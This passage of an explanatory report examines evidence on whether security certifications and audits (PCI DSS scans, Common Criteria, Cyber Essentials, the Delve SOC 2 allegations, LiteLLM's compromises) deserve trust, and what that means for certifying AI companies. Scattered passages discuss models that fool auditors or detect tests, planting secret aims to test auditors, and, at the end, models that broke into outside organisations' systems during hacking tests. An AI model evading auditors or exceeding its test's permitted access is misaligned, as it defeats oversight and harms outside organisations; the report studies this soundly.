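The 29% figure can't be used to estimate how often ISO/IEC 27001 or SOC 2 auditors report falsely. Gujarat's audit firms competed on price for small contracts, whereas a large accounting firm has much more to lose from a scandal. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation can work better in a market with a few big firms, but think the financial crisis showed that it is not enough without supervision. In every audit market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor. The incentive to report favorably exists at AI companies too, and the 2026 allegations against Delve, a company that sells compliance services, have made it a practical concern.

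Parts of the remedy would be easy to copy. AI companies could pay into a fund, and an independent body could assign the auditors. Auditors need time to learn an AI developer's systems, so the body might assign an auditor for several years, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for financial audits.

Rechecks would be a bigger change. The AICPA's peer reviewers read an auditor's files, whereas the colleges in Gujarat returned to the chimneys to repeat the measurements. At Calder, a second team would likewise retest a fifth of the login controls, within weeks and without warning. To recheck the misuse tests, it could open new accounts and imitate the same fraudster. Large differences between the two sets of results would suggest that the first auditor had been careless or dishonest.

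This works because auditors can independently measure whether an account has a login control or how much dust a chimney emits. Nobody has such a measurement for misalignment. A model that fooled the first team would fool the second in the same way, and a bonus for matching results would reward both teams for the same mistake.

Plant operators in Gujarat knew when the auditor was coming and could turn on their pollution filters for the day. The colleges that inspected the plants avoided this problem by arriving unannounced, but unannounced tests would not be enough for an AI model that can detect a test from its content.

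### Planted flaws in an online shop

Even an honest auditor may miss things. To measure how much, Rahaman, Wang and Yao built an online shop and planted flaws in it (*Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, 2020).

Shops that take card payments must comply with PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard. Every three months, a shop fills in a self-assessment questionnaire and has a scanning company probe its website from outside. Only larger shops, generally those with more than a million transactions a year, may need a visit from an auditor. Most online shops therefore undergo only the questionnaire and the scan.

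Rahaman and colleagues put 35 flaws into their shop, 29 of which a scanner could in principle detect from outside. Under the rules, a shop has to fix 26 of those 29 before it can pass. The researchers ordered scans from six companies, four of which the PCI council had approved. After each scan, they fixed only what the scanner required and ordered another, until the shop passed.

| Scanner | Listed price | Approved | Flaws found, of 29 | Flaws left when the shop passed | Found but left unfixed |
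|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2,190 a year | Yes | 21 | 7 | 0 |
| 5 | $250 a year | Yes | 16 | 15 | 3 |
| 1 and 4 | $2,995 and $495 a year | Yes | 17 | 18 | 7 |
| 6 | $59 a quarter | No | 16 | 20 | 7 |
| 3 | $67 a month | No | 7 | 25 | 4 |

All six companies certified a shop that still had serious flaws. For example, none of them noticed that the shop sent customers' login details without encryption. None found the two planted openings for SQL injection, a common attack in which someone types database commands into a form, even though each scanner sent the shop between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests.

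The last column of the table shows that every scanner detected that anyone on the internet could reach the shop's database. This should have meant automatic failure, but only scanners 2 and 5 required a fix. Better technology would not have helped the others, because they had already found the problem. Rahaman and colleagues point out that a lenient scanner may earn more, since customers who keep failing may go elsewhere, but they did not test whether this was the reason. The paper's abstract says all six scanners broke the council's guidelines, while its main text says five did.

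A customer could not have judged the scanners by price. The most expensive performed exactly like one that cost a sixth as much, because both used the same scanning system. A customer also could not look up how a particular scanner performed, because some vendors' terms forbid publishing tests of their scanners and the researchers had to leave out all the names.

Strictness also had a drawback. Scanner 2, the best of the six, reported an SQL injection flaw that did not exist, and the researchers had to change harmless code to pass. Some of the flaws that the card industry's scanners missed are hard to detect from outside. When the researchers tried four general website scanners on them, two commercial products found none and two free ones found one each.

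Rahaman and colleagues then ran 17 gentler checks on 1,203 live shops and found that 86% had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them from certification. This is weaker evidence than the results from the planted flaws. The researchers assumed that the shops had passed their scans because banks require it, but they did not confirm this, and a flaw could have appeared after the last scan.

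Much of the 86% comes from a single problem of medium severity. At 63% of the shops, the website loaded code from elsewhere without checking it for tampering. More serious problems were less common. About 14% sent sensitive information without encryption, and 9% ran remote-access software with known weaknesses.

The experiment is small and dates from 2019. AI models that can take over a hardened network would probably find more of the planted flaws than those scanners did. The study did not cover auditors who visit in person, so it provides little evidence about ISO/IEC 27001 or SOC 2 audits. But it does show that checking from outside is limited, since a scanner could verify the answers to only 31 of the 340 questions in the most detailed questionnaire for shops.

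### Planting flaws for AI auditors

The four approved scanners had passed a test with planted flaws, which the PCI council requires before approval. They still missed many of the flaws in an unfamiliar shop. When Rahaman and colleagues shared their results, the council replied that it keeps changing its tests to stop scanners from gaming them. It also warns or removes scanners after customers complain.

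Accreditation bodies could adopt the same method for AI. Besides watching certifiers at work, they could plant faults in a copy of Calder's systems, such as ten accounts that should have been closed and a disabled fraud monitor, and count how many a certifier misses. This would directly measure how well the certifier detects both security and misuse problems.

Researchers could plant misalignment by training a model to pursue a secret aim, then ask auditors to find it. They would know the truth about that one aim, so they could check the auditors' answers. An auditor who found nine out of ten planted aims would deserve more trust than one who found two. But nobody knows whether aims that develop by accident during training resemble planted ones, so an auditor who did well on this test might still miss accidental aims in the models that companies sell.

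### What people read into a label

A buyer who sees a certificate usually doesn't know how strict the auditor was. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) studied how members of the public react to a certificate, using the Digital Trust Label, a real Swiss label for digital services. The label has 35 criteria in four groups: security, data protection, reliability and "fair user interaction", which includes treating all users equally. Independent auditors check a service against the criteria, and the label lasts three years.

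The researchers interviewed 12 people and then surveyed 302 others, who matched the Swiss population in age and gender. Each respondent chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music recommendations, route planning or price comparison). They rated both from 0 to 100, learned about the label, and then rated both again as if each had received the label.

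| Average rating | Before | With the label |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.2 |

The label raised every rating, especially where the stakes were high. When asked where they would prefer a label, 63% of participants chose their high-stakes use and 22% their low-stakes one. Even so, people trusted a labelled system for high-stakes decisions less than an unlabelled one for everyday tasks.

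Of the 12 people interviewed about the label, 11 understood security in a way that matched the official definition, but only two did so for fair user interaction. Some interviewees also noticed that the label left out how often the AI was right, and one worry was that the label could lead to "blind trust". In the survey, only 55% of respondents thought that the label addressed their concerns about AI.

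About 49% of people said the government should award a label, 37% named a non-governmental organisation, and only 5% named a company, although most certifiers are companies. Opinions were less uniform in a later interview study, *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025). One person wanted a central authority so that companies could not invent their own labels, while another valued access to the certification method so that they could check the system themselves.

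An important weakness of the survey is that the same people gave both sets of ratings, and no comparison group rated the systems twice without seeing a label. Some participants may have raised their scores because they guessed what the researchers expected. The foundation behind the label also contributed 2,500 Swiss francs to the survey, although it had no part in the design or analysis.

More recent experiments with comparison groups mostly support the result. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) found in three experiments that a certification label increased trust in AI and people's intention to use it. Labels that listed the principles behind them worked better than simple ones. The first experiment compared people who saw a label with people who did not, but it recruited its 128 participants through social media and direct messages, and about two thirds of them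 lived in Germany. However, *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which AI certification labels had no effect.

de Almeida and colleagues also found that people who had seen a labelled system trusted unlabelled ones less. A company with a safe product could therefore lose customers because it had no certificate. That gives companies a reason to get one, and if customers cannot tell strict certifiers from lenient ones, a lenient certifier will do. Scharowski and colleagues add that a missing label is ambiguous, because the product may have failed an audit or never had one.

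Participants in the Swiss survey rated imaginary systems, so there was no real performance to compare their trust with. The label would presumably have reassured them just as much about a system that did not deserve it. They were also members of the public, whereas readers of SOC 2 reports are mostly corporate customers, who may know more about what an audit covers.

A label could instead warn people about a system's faults. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to agree with and flatter users. Some saw no label, some a notice that they were talking to an AI, and others a warning about sycophancy, with or without an explanation of its effects. The sycophancy warnings slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations,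 but had little effect on how much its advice influenced them. If Calder's certificate stated that it does not cover misalignment, customers might likewise think a little less of the chatbot without being more careful about following its advice.

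## Records of certified products and firms

Researchers can check whether certified products and firms deserve trust by looking at what happened to them in ordinary use. This is easiest for Common Criteria, because its national schemes publish lists of certified products, and a report on each evaluation and the vendor's Security Target are usually public too.

### Flaws in Common Criteria products

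A Common Criteria evaluation takes months or years and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. In *sec-certs* (2023), Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic collected the documents for 5,356 Common Criteria certificates, of which 1,631 were active. They compared them with the US National Vulnerability Database, a public list of known security flaws, to see how the certified products had fared.

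The database records the vendor, name and version of each affected product, while a certificate has a free-form title. The team therefore wrote software that links a certificate to a product in the database if the vendor is the same, the main version numbers agree and the names are similar enough. Two of the researchers checked the links for 100 certificates by hand and found that 89% were correct.

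The software linked at least one known flaw to 362 certified products, about 7% of the total. The other 93% may also have had flaws, because the software could match only 684 products to the database's catalogue and some flaws never get an entry. Janovsky and colleagues therefore consider their count a minimum, but it is also inflated by wrong links and by flaws in parts of a product that nobody had evaluated.

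About 41% of the flaws became public before the product's certification date and 59% afterwards. The researchers excluded smartcards from these figures because the smartcard industry does not use the database as its main place to report flaws. They found only two distinct smartcard flaws, affecting 23 certificates, and the missing information would have made smartcards look almost perfect.

The 59% figure does not by itself show that the evaluators did bad work. Suppose a product gets its certificate one year after release and people use it for four more years. If researchers find flaws at a steady rate, 80% of them will become public after certification, however careful the evaluator was. Some of those flaws may depend on attack methods that nobody knew when the product was certified.

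Evaluators also do less than many buyers assume. *SoK* (2026), a review of how Common Criteria evaluations fail, describes the usual procedure for products evaluated against a standard profile for their type. The evaluator searches public sources for known flaws that might apply to the product, then tests whether an attacker with limited time, ordinary equipment and public knowledge could exploit them. The search cannot find flaws published after it ends.

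Flaws that were public before certification are more awkward, because the evaluator could have found them. The vendor may have fixed them by then, but the public documents do not show which fixes a product contains. Janovsky and colleagues found at least one product with three flaws that were public before certification but that the vendor fixed only three years after it.

The scope of an evaluation can also hide problems. One certificate for a network camera treated the network connection as trusted, so the evaluators probably never tested it. When new flaws were discovered in other products, their vendors argued that the flaws fell outside the evaluated part of the product, and gave their reasons in a report that outsiders cannot read.

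Janovsky and colleagues found that products evaluated more strictly tended to have less severe flaws. They used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no consistent relationship. The average severity of a product's flaws had a correlation of −0.28 with its overall assurance level and −0.34 with the depth of the vulnerability analysis. The correlations with the number of flaws were close to zero. These results are mildly encouraging, but the calculation did not adjust for the type of product. Simple devices that seek a high level may have less severe flaws regardless of how strictly they are evaluated.

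The biggest gap in the study is the lack of a comparison group of uncertified products. The team found that certified products have much the same kinds of flaw as open-source software, such as programs that write past the end of their allotted memory. But certified products could have the same mix of flaws and still have far fewer overall.

The Masaryk software also collects certificates under FIPS 140, an American standard for the hardware or software that encrypts data, but the flaw counts cover only Common Criteria. Mariia Bakhtina of the same university told Zorz that a FIPS 140 certificate covers the encryption module, not the application around it. An AI company could use a validated module to encrypt its customers' conversations and still leave them open to anyone who guesses an administrator's password.

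### Fourteen years in a certified chip

Some flaws go undetected in even the strictest evaluations. Thomas Roche and others at the security firm NinjaLab found one, known as EUCLEAK, in the encryption software that the chipmaker Infineon supplies with its security chips. The duration of one step in a calculation varied slightly with a secret number, so someone with physical access to the chip could measure its electromagnetic emissions, work out the secret key and clone the device. The affected products included the YubiKey 5, a small token that people plug in to prove their identity when they log in.

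The researchers estimated that the flaw had existed for more than 14 years, according to a passage from their paper that a reader posted on Schneier on Security (2024). In that time the chips and the faulty software went through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations and nearly 30 reviews of later changes. The evaluations were all at the two highest levels of vulnerability analysis, so the low level of attack described in *SoK* does not explain the failure.

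If each of the 80 evaluations had had an independent 5% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all of them would miss it would have been 0.95⁸⁰, or less than 2%. Either each evaluation's chance was much smaller than 5%, or the evaluations were not independent, and both are plausible. The evaluators of a smartcard can rely on the existing certificate for the chip inside it, so a flaw that one laboratory missed can go undetected in many later evaluations. A company with several certificates may likewise provide less assurance than the same number of independent audits would, if its auditors relied on one another's work.

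EUCLEAK does not show that the evaluations were useless. Laboratories keep their detailed results confidential, so outsiders learn about the flaws that evaluators missed but rarely about those that vendors had to fix before certification. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) also reports that Infineon corrected the software quickly once it knew about the flaw. Germany's cybersecurity agency had to recertify some affected products with the updated software, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*.

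Certificates can also help after a flaw is discovered. In 2017, researchers discovered ROCA, a different weakness in Infineon chips, which affected Estonia's identity cards. EU members received a memo about ROCA in June, but it named the company that assembled the affected products, not the maker of the chip. The Estonian government did not learn that its cards were affected until early September, shortly before local elections in which people could use the cards to vote online.

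Janovsky and colleagues later used the certificates to trace the flaw. Their software linked 16 certificates to it directly and found 119 more that referred to those. An automatic search from the memo alone would have missed the Estonian card, because it took expert knowledge to recognise that the products shared the same encryption software. With that knowledge, the search was fairly simple. A public record of which products run on which version of an AI model would help a regulator in the same way if the model turned out to have a dangerous fault.

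### Cyber Essentials

The most favourable evidence concerns Cyber Essentials, a British scheme that certifies organisations. It requires five kinds of control: firewalls, secure settings, limits on user access, protection against malicious software, and prompt security updates. For the basic certificate, an organisation assesses itself and a certification body reviews its answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, independent testers also check a sample of its systems. Both certificates last a year. The scheme awarded 61,430 certificates between July 2025 and June 2026, about a quarter of them at the Plus level (Muncaster, 2026, *Cyber Essentials Has Record Year but Takeup Remains Low*).

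Two studies give good reason to think that the controls work. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which the British government commissioned, cites a 2015 study in which the five controls countered 99% of 200 flaws that attackers could exploit over the internet. A 2019 study of 137 flaws that applied to at least one of 20 small and medium-sized firms found that the controls fully countered 69% and partly countered another 29%. But an organisation can use the controls without a certificate. In a 2023 government survey, a fifth of British businesses said that they had all five in place, far more than were certified.

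Pye Tait Consulting tried to measure what the scheme itself contributed by surveying 606 organisations that had a certificate or had let one lapse, and 516 that had never had one. In the first group, 82% were confident that the controls had improved their protection, and 85% thought the scheme had improved their understanding of the risks. Certified organisations also worried more about an attack, rating their concern at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 in the other group.

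These answers are mostly opinions, and the evaluation did not count successful attacks. Organisations that had never been certified were about as confident in their security as the others, and Pye Tait Consulting thinks they were probably overconfident. Certified organisations could be overconfident too. When asked whether they had noticed fewer incidents since using the scheme to manage their suppliers, 8% of respondents said yes, 35% said no and 57% could not tell.

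The two groups also differed from the start. Certification bodies passed the survey to their clients, while interviewers telephoned 8,845 other organisations and got answers from 491, about 6%. Pye Tait Consulting adjusted the never-certified group's answers for size and region but could not match the organisations in detail. Of the certified group, 26% also used ISO/IEC 27001, compared with 11% of the others. Certified organisations thought it very likely that they would have adopted the controls anyway, with average ratings between 8.4 and 9.2 out of 10. If they were right, certification changed little, but people easily overestimate what they would have done.

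Insurance claims are better evidence because they record events instead of opinions. NCSC (2022) reported that small and medium-sized firms with Cyber Essentials were 60% less likely to need to claim. Its review the next year reported that certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than organisations with the same policy but no certificate. NCSC (2024) gave the figure as 92%. In a speech published by the UK government, a minister cited the 92% and said "we can now prove" that the scheme improves security.

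That claim is too strong. If 100 of every 10,000 uncertified policyholders claimed in a year, the three figures would mean that 40, 20 and 8 of every 10,000 certified policyholders did. The scheme covered the same five areas throughout, so it is unlikely to have become five times as effective in two years. The insurer may have compared different groups, or there may have been so few claims that chance affected the figures. Readers would need the number of policyholders and claims in each group to judge them.

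How organisations got their insurance also matters. NCSC explains that the data come from the provider of the free policy that accompanies the certificate. Eligible organisations have a turnover below £20 million and get up to £25,000 of cover. Some that Pye Tait Consulting interviewed already had larger policies elsewhere. They might claim on those after an attack, leaving no claim on the free policy. An organisation that seeks out and pays for cover may also have more reason to expect trouble than one that gets it free.

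National figures do not show whether certification reduces incidents either. Hinton (2026) reports in *AI Didn't Create The UK's Cyber Weaknesses. It Revealed Them* that Cyber Essentials certificates rose by about 20% in the year to August 2026, while the number of nationally significant incidents recorded by NCSC fell from 204 to 80. But most British firms have no certificate, and NCSC cautions that incident numbers do not follow a simple trend, so the fall could have happened without the scheme.

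### Websites with privacy seals

Certified firms can also be less trustworthy than uncertified ones. In 2006, the best-known privacy seal for websites came from TRUSTe, which checked how sites handled personal information. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Benjamin Edelman compared TRUSTe's list of certified sites with ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that warned people about sites that sent spam or distributed unwanted software. In a sample of more than 500,000 popular sites, 5.4% of those with the seal were untrustworthy according to SiteAdvisor's data, compared with 2.5% of the rest.

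Edelman (2006) attributes this to adverse selection, in which certification attracts the applicants who least deserve it. A dubious site gains more from a seal than a well-known shop does, because customers already trust the shop, while the site's visitors have seen the same seal on honest sites. Certifiers also profit from leniency, as Gujarat's auditors did, and Edelman thinks this makes tough rules unlikely.

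TRUSTe rejected the conclusion, replying on its blog that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to change something before it got the seal (TRUSTe, 2006). Virus Bulletin's *Web trust symbol can't be trusted* (2006) reports that the company also called the method false and said many of the worst sites were no longer on its list. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, so he may have had an interest in the result.

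Both sides could be right. Suppose 10.8% of TRUSTe's clients had untrustworthy sites at first, and its requirements halved that share to 5.4%. The seal would have improved the sites that received it, but still misled visitors who took it as a sign that a site was better than average.

The seal and the ratings also measured different things. A site could follow its privacy policy fully and still distribute unwanted software, so visitors who took the seal as a general sign of trustworthiness would have been misled even if TRUSTe had enforced its privacy rules perfectly.

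Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* finds that the difference persists among complex commercial sites. But the result does not apply to every scheme, and the paper contrasts TRUSTe with a competing seal, BBBOnline. A certifier's strictness can therefore affect which applicants it attracts.

### How selection can mislead

The British insurance figures and Edelman's study show opposite results, but selection could distort both. A useless certificate can look protective if safer organisations tend to seek it, and a useful one can look harmful if riskier organisations do.

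Suppose that careful firms have a 5% chance of a breach each year and careless firms a 20% chance. Two schemes each have 1,000 certified firms and 1,000 uncertified firms for comparison. Scheme A has no effect on security, but 800 of the firms that join are careful. Scheme B halves the breach risk of every firm that joins, but 800 of them are careless firms that want the certificate. The uncertified group in each scheme has the opposite mix.

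| | Breaches among certified firms | Breaches among uncertified firms |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme A, no effect | 40 careful + 40 careless = 80 | 10 careful + 160 careless = 170 |
| Scheme B, halves the risk | 5 careful + 80 careless = 85 | 40 careful + 40 careless = 80 |

Someone who saw only the breach totals would recommend the wrong scheme. Firms certified under Scheme A have 53% fewer breaches, but the certificate had no effect on breaches. Scheme B's certificate prevented 85 breaches, even though the firms that hold it still have slightly more than the others.

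Real organisations differ in this way. The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026) interviews the same medium and large businesses and charities more than once. Of those that reported a harmful incident at the first interview, 57% reported another at the second, while 16% of those that had reported no incident reported a harmful one later. Past victims also adopted the full set of Cyber Essentials controls 2.5 times as fast as they abandoned it, compared with 1.1 times for organisations without an incident.

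A single survey could make security controls look harmful, because the organisations that adopt them are also the ones most likely to be attacked again. The researchers found no significant difference of this kind for formal standards such as Cyber Essentials and ISO/IEC 27001. Organisations that seek certificates may differ from those that adopt only the controls, perhaps because many seek certificates to win contracts.

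The survey also gives a rough idea of how much selection could explain. If every certified organisation had the 16% risk and every uncertified one the 57% risk, certified organisations would have 72% fewer harmful incidents even if the certificate had no effect. Even this extreme case falls short of the insurer's 92%. Either Cyber Essentials helps, or the insured groups differ in another way, such as how readily they claim. The comparison is only approximate because most organisations in the insurance data are probably smaller than those in the survey.

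### Separating selection from effect

Comparing the same organisations before and after certification seems to avoid the problem but creates another, because many people improve their security just after something has gone wrong. In the British survey, 43% of the organisations with a harmful incident at the first interview had none at the second, whatever they had done in between. If they had all bought a certificate after the first incident, the seller could have attributed the whole improvement to the certificate.

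A random draw would solve this, as it did for the auditors in Gujarat. The government could pay for Cyber Essentials at 4,000 randomly chosen small firms and leave 4,000 similar firms to decide for themselves. Suppose 60% of the first group and 10% of the second get certified, and 10% of the first group and 12% of the second later suffer a breach. For every 100 firms, the offer would have led to 50 extra certificates and prevented two breaches. Each extra certificate would therefore have lowered a firm's risk of a breach by four percentage points on average.

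This works because the researchers compare every firm that got the offer, including those that ignored it, with every firm that did not, so it doesn't matter that careful firms are more likely to accept. The groups would have to be about this large, since chance could easily hide a difference between 10% and 12% in a smaller trial.

When researchers cannot arrange a random draw, they can sometimes use existing rules to make a similar comparison. The British government has required Cyber Essentials for certain contracts since 2014, and 35% of the certified organisations in Pye Tait Consulting's survey gave this as their main reason for joining. Researchers could compare suppliers whose contracts only just fell under the requirement with those whose contracts fell just outside it. They could also compare applicants that barely passed with those that barely failed, if certifiers shared their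 records of failures.

In any comparison, an outside party should count incidents the same way for both groups, because a certified firm that monitors its systems may notice ten intrusions while a careless competitor notices none. For products, the same testers could spend equal time attacking certified and uncertified ones. This would also correct for the extra attention security researchers give to well-known products.

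### ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001

In Britain, Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 53 organisations that had an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate but had never had Cyber Essentials, and 42% said they met only some of its five basic controls. The sample is small, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, and an organisation may have had good reasons to protect itself differently. But a buyer should not assume that an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate includes everything Cyber Essentials requires.

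Incident rates among firms that use ISO/IEC 27001 are hard to interpret because large firms are more likely to use it. In the British longitudinal survey, 24% of large businesses said they followed the standard, compared with 16% of medium-sized ones. Large businesses were also more likely to suffer consequences from an incident, such as lost access to files (30% compared with 20%). A study that ignored size could make the standard look worse than it is.

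Profits and share prices would be poor substitutes for incident records, because a certificate can raise a firm's profits by attracting customers even if it doesn't improve security. In the Cyber Essentials survey, 69% of certified organisations thought the scheme had made them more competitive. A study of financial results would show whether certification is profitable, but an outsider who wants to hold a firm to account needs to know about harm.

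None of these studies covers ISO/IEC 42001, and the standard's short history limits what a study could find. Even a certificate that Schellman issued in September 2024 would still be in its first term. Tesseract Academy found that outsiders struggle to list the certificate holders, which makes it hard to divide companies into certified and uncertified groups. There are also too few frontier developers for a trial of any kind, and OpenAI and Anthropic already have certificates.

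Researchers would also have to decide what to count. Breaches and insurance claims would miss most of the harm that companies are expected to consider under ISO/IEC 42001, such as fraud committed with a chatbot or actions an agent takes beyond its instructions. A company that had never looked for such harm might find much more of it after certification and appear to have got worse. The study would therefore need an outside measure, such as how long a company takes to notice a planted fraudster.

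The many ordinary businesses that use AI would make better trial subjects than frontier developers. A certifier such as BSI probably has enough applicants for a small trial. If some had to wait, it could choose the order at random, and testers could examine all of them before the second half began certification. With 50 organisations in each half, the trial would probably detect a fall from 40% to 15% in the share that overlook a planted fraudster, but could easily miss a fall from 40% to 30%.

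## Case reports from AI companies in 2026

Nobody can yet compare certified AI developers with uncertified ones, but outsiders can study individual failures at several AI companies in 2026. In some cases, critics allege that the auditors behind the certificates did little or no checking. In others, nobody disputes the certificates, but AI models broke into other organisations' computers during tests that the certificates may not have covered.

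### The allegations against Delve

Delve sells software that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 27001 certificates. Its founders dropped out of MIT in 2023 to build the company, which quickly reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). In December 2025, hundreds of its clients' audit reports leaked through an online spreadsheet that anyone could open.

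An employee of one of Delve's clients compared notes with people at other clients and published the results anonymously in March 2026. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) alleges that the company wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions and that the audit firms simply signed them. It also says that clients could accept ready-made evidence, including a list of ten standard risks and minutes of board meetings that had never taken place. Each client reportedly got a public "trust page" that listed its security measures and was complete before the client had done any work.

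DeepDelver's company negotiated the price of a SOC 2 report down from $15,000 to $6,000, with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and a 200-hour penetration test included. Even if the full $6,000 had gone to the penetration test, it would have paid only $30 an hour. DeepDelver writes that the company received only an automated scan and never the penetration test, although its trust page listed both. As with the pollution audits in Gujarat, a price too low to cover the work is a reason to doubt that anyone did it.

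The strongest evidence is in the leaked files, where 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports used nearly identical standard language, down to the same grammatical mistakes, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). All 259 Type II reports contained word-for-word the same auditor's conclusions, including a sentence with a missing word. DeepDelver also alleges that some conclusions were written before the period they covered had ended, and that auditors passed controls for which they had no evidence.

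Delve denies the allegations. On 20 March it replied that independent licensed auditors, not Delve, conduct the audits and issue the reports, and that customers can bring their own auditor. It attributes the similarities to standard templates. On 24 March it offered its customers free repeat audits and penetration tests, according to TechInformed.

The template explanation accounts for part of the evidence. Auditors often use standard wording for their opinions, so a shared mistake proves that they copied a text, but they might still have done the tests. The alleged timing is harder to explain, since nobody can judge how controls worked throughout a Type II report's period before that period ends. Delve could reply that any conclusions written earlier were drafts for the auditor to confirm or change. The auditors' working papers could settle this, because they should show which records each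 auditor sampled, when, and what failed.

Some clients may share the responsibility. DeepDelver admits that the company knew Delve's ready-made policies were inaccurate but adopted them because it had no time to rewrite them. If the allegations are true, a buyer who relied on a false report could have a complaint against the client that showed it, the accounting firm that signed it and the software company that drafted it, and each could blame the others.

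### Consequences for Delve and its auditors

Customers and investors reacted first. Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that had backed Delve, ended the relationship. Delve's chief operating officer confirmed this in a post, according to *Embattled startup Delve has 'parted ways' with Y Combinator*, from UDLAP's Observatorio Global. Several AI companies, including Lovable and Wispr Flow, announced that they were moving to Delve's rivals, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Publicity prompted these reactions, which do not establish whether the allegations are true.

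By early December 2026, public reporting showed no finding against Delve by a court or regulator. Several law firms were investigating a data breach at Mercor, which supplies people to train AI models, and Captain Compliance's page *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed* ties the breach to Delve. This is weak evidence, because the law firms were looking into possible claims and the page advertises one of Delve's competitors.

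The AICPA can discipline its members but not Delve, which is not an accounting firm. In a notice quoted in Lema's *The gap in AICPA peer review for new CPA firms*, the AICPA promised action if the auditors involved had broken professional standards, avoided peer review or worked without a licence. Lema, which sells security software, points out that a new firm can sign reports for some time before its first peer review.

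The AICPA partly answered the template defence in its May guidance, which names no firm. Journal of Accountancy reports that a reviewer who finds identical work across a firm's clients will probably classify the audits as "nonconforming". The firm may then have to change its quality controls or pay an outsider to check its finished audits. Under this guidance, an auditor who copies a risk assessment from one client to the next has done the job badly, even if every control works.

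Probo's *An open letter to AICPA and ISO accreditation bodies* (2026) complains that bad audit firms kept their licences even though people had reported them many times. Probo sells compliance services, so it gains if customers distrust its competitors. But the AICPA and the accreditation bodies could make its claim easy to test by publishing how many complaints they received and what they did about each.

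*AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the AICPA also opened a consultation in October on changing the SOC 2 criteria. Better criteria would help honest auditors but would not change how a firm operates if it signs whatever it receives.

The leak exposed a weakness in keeping these reports private. A client that saw only its own report would notice nothing odd, since a report can look normal until someone compares it with another client's. In this case, comparing almost any two would have been enough to notice something odd. A supervisor that received every report could compare them all automatically without publishing any.

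### LiteLLM's two compromises

LiteLLM makes a gateway that lets developers use more than 100 AI models. On 24 March 2026, the day Delve offered free repeat audits, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM's software on PyPI, the public registry for Python code. The software collected passwords and access keys from any computer that ran it. An outside researcher's firm says it was the first to alert PyPI, which blocked the two versions after about 40 minutes.

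A week later, PyPI Stats recorded about 3.5 million downloads of LiteLLM in one day. That rate would give about 97,000 downloads in 40 minutes, though many would have been of older, clean versions.

LiteLLM's website described the company as certified to SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, and TechCrunch reported that Delve had handled the earlier certification, according to TechInformed. Nobody has shown that a bad certificate led to the attack. The attackers got in through a compromised security scanner that LiteLLM used to check its code. An honest SOC 2 auditor would normally look at how a company manages its suppliers, and might have objected to the permanent passwords that LiteLLM used for publishing releases, but might also have sampled other things and found nothing. Delve had hundreds of clients, so one breach is little evidence that its clients were less secure than other companies.

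The certificates could still have misled people. LiteLLM offered enterprise customers the full reports on request. A developer who downloaded the package from PyPI could see that LiteLLM claimed to be certified, but not whether the auditors had examined how it publishes its software. LiteLLM's cloud service, which enterprise customers may have cared about more, was unaffected.

LiteLLM paused its releases, replaced the exposed credentials and hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate. On 30 March it announced that it would seek new certificates using Vanta, a competitor of Delve, and independent auditors it had not yet named.

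On 21 October, attackers published another malicious version of LiteLLM, an incident that *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) calls "a strong illustration of the risks". Two days later, LiteLLM published a detailed account of how the attackers did it. In May, someone had accidentally put a master key for an experimental system into a public code repository. Staff noticed quickly and listed the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. An attacker used the key on 10 October, 136 days after the leak, and gained full control of the company's code repositories.

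LiteLLM normally required a special account, locked to a physical device in its office, to approve each release. Only days earlier, it had relaxed this rule to publish fixes faster, allowing any two engineers to approve a release. The attacker had stolen two engineers' credentials. Wang points out that the attacker could have removed the rule anyway. The malicious version stayed on PyPI for about an hour and 43 minutes, much longer than in March, and in LiteLLM's container registries for about an hour more.

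Security audits ordinarily check whether exposed keys have been cancelled and who can approve a release. An auditor who visited in the summer, picked the exposed key from LiteLLM's list and asked for proof of its cancellation would have found the problem, but a visit in April would have been too early. An annual audit could not be expected to catch a rule that the company had relaxed that week. Whether the new auditors were at fault also depends on whether they had finished by October and whether the experimental system was within their scope.

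LiteLLM voluntarily explained both compromises to its users. In its October account, it names the authors, gives times to the minute and admits that some of its earlier updates were wrong. A customer could learn far more about the company's security from this account than from a certificate, but only after the damage was done.

### Models that broke into other organisations during tests

The developers of the most capable models test how well those models can hack, usually with the customer safeguards switched off. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that models had gone beyond such tests and entered real systems.

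| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside systems entered | Hugging Face, Modal Labs and accounts on other services | Three organisations in the first three incidents; a fourth incident came to light later | One unnamed company |
| Who noticed | Hugging Face, then OpenAI's own monitoring | Anthropic, in a search of old test records | Unclear |
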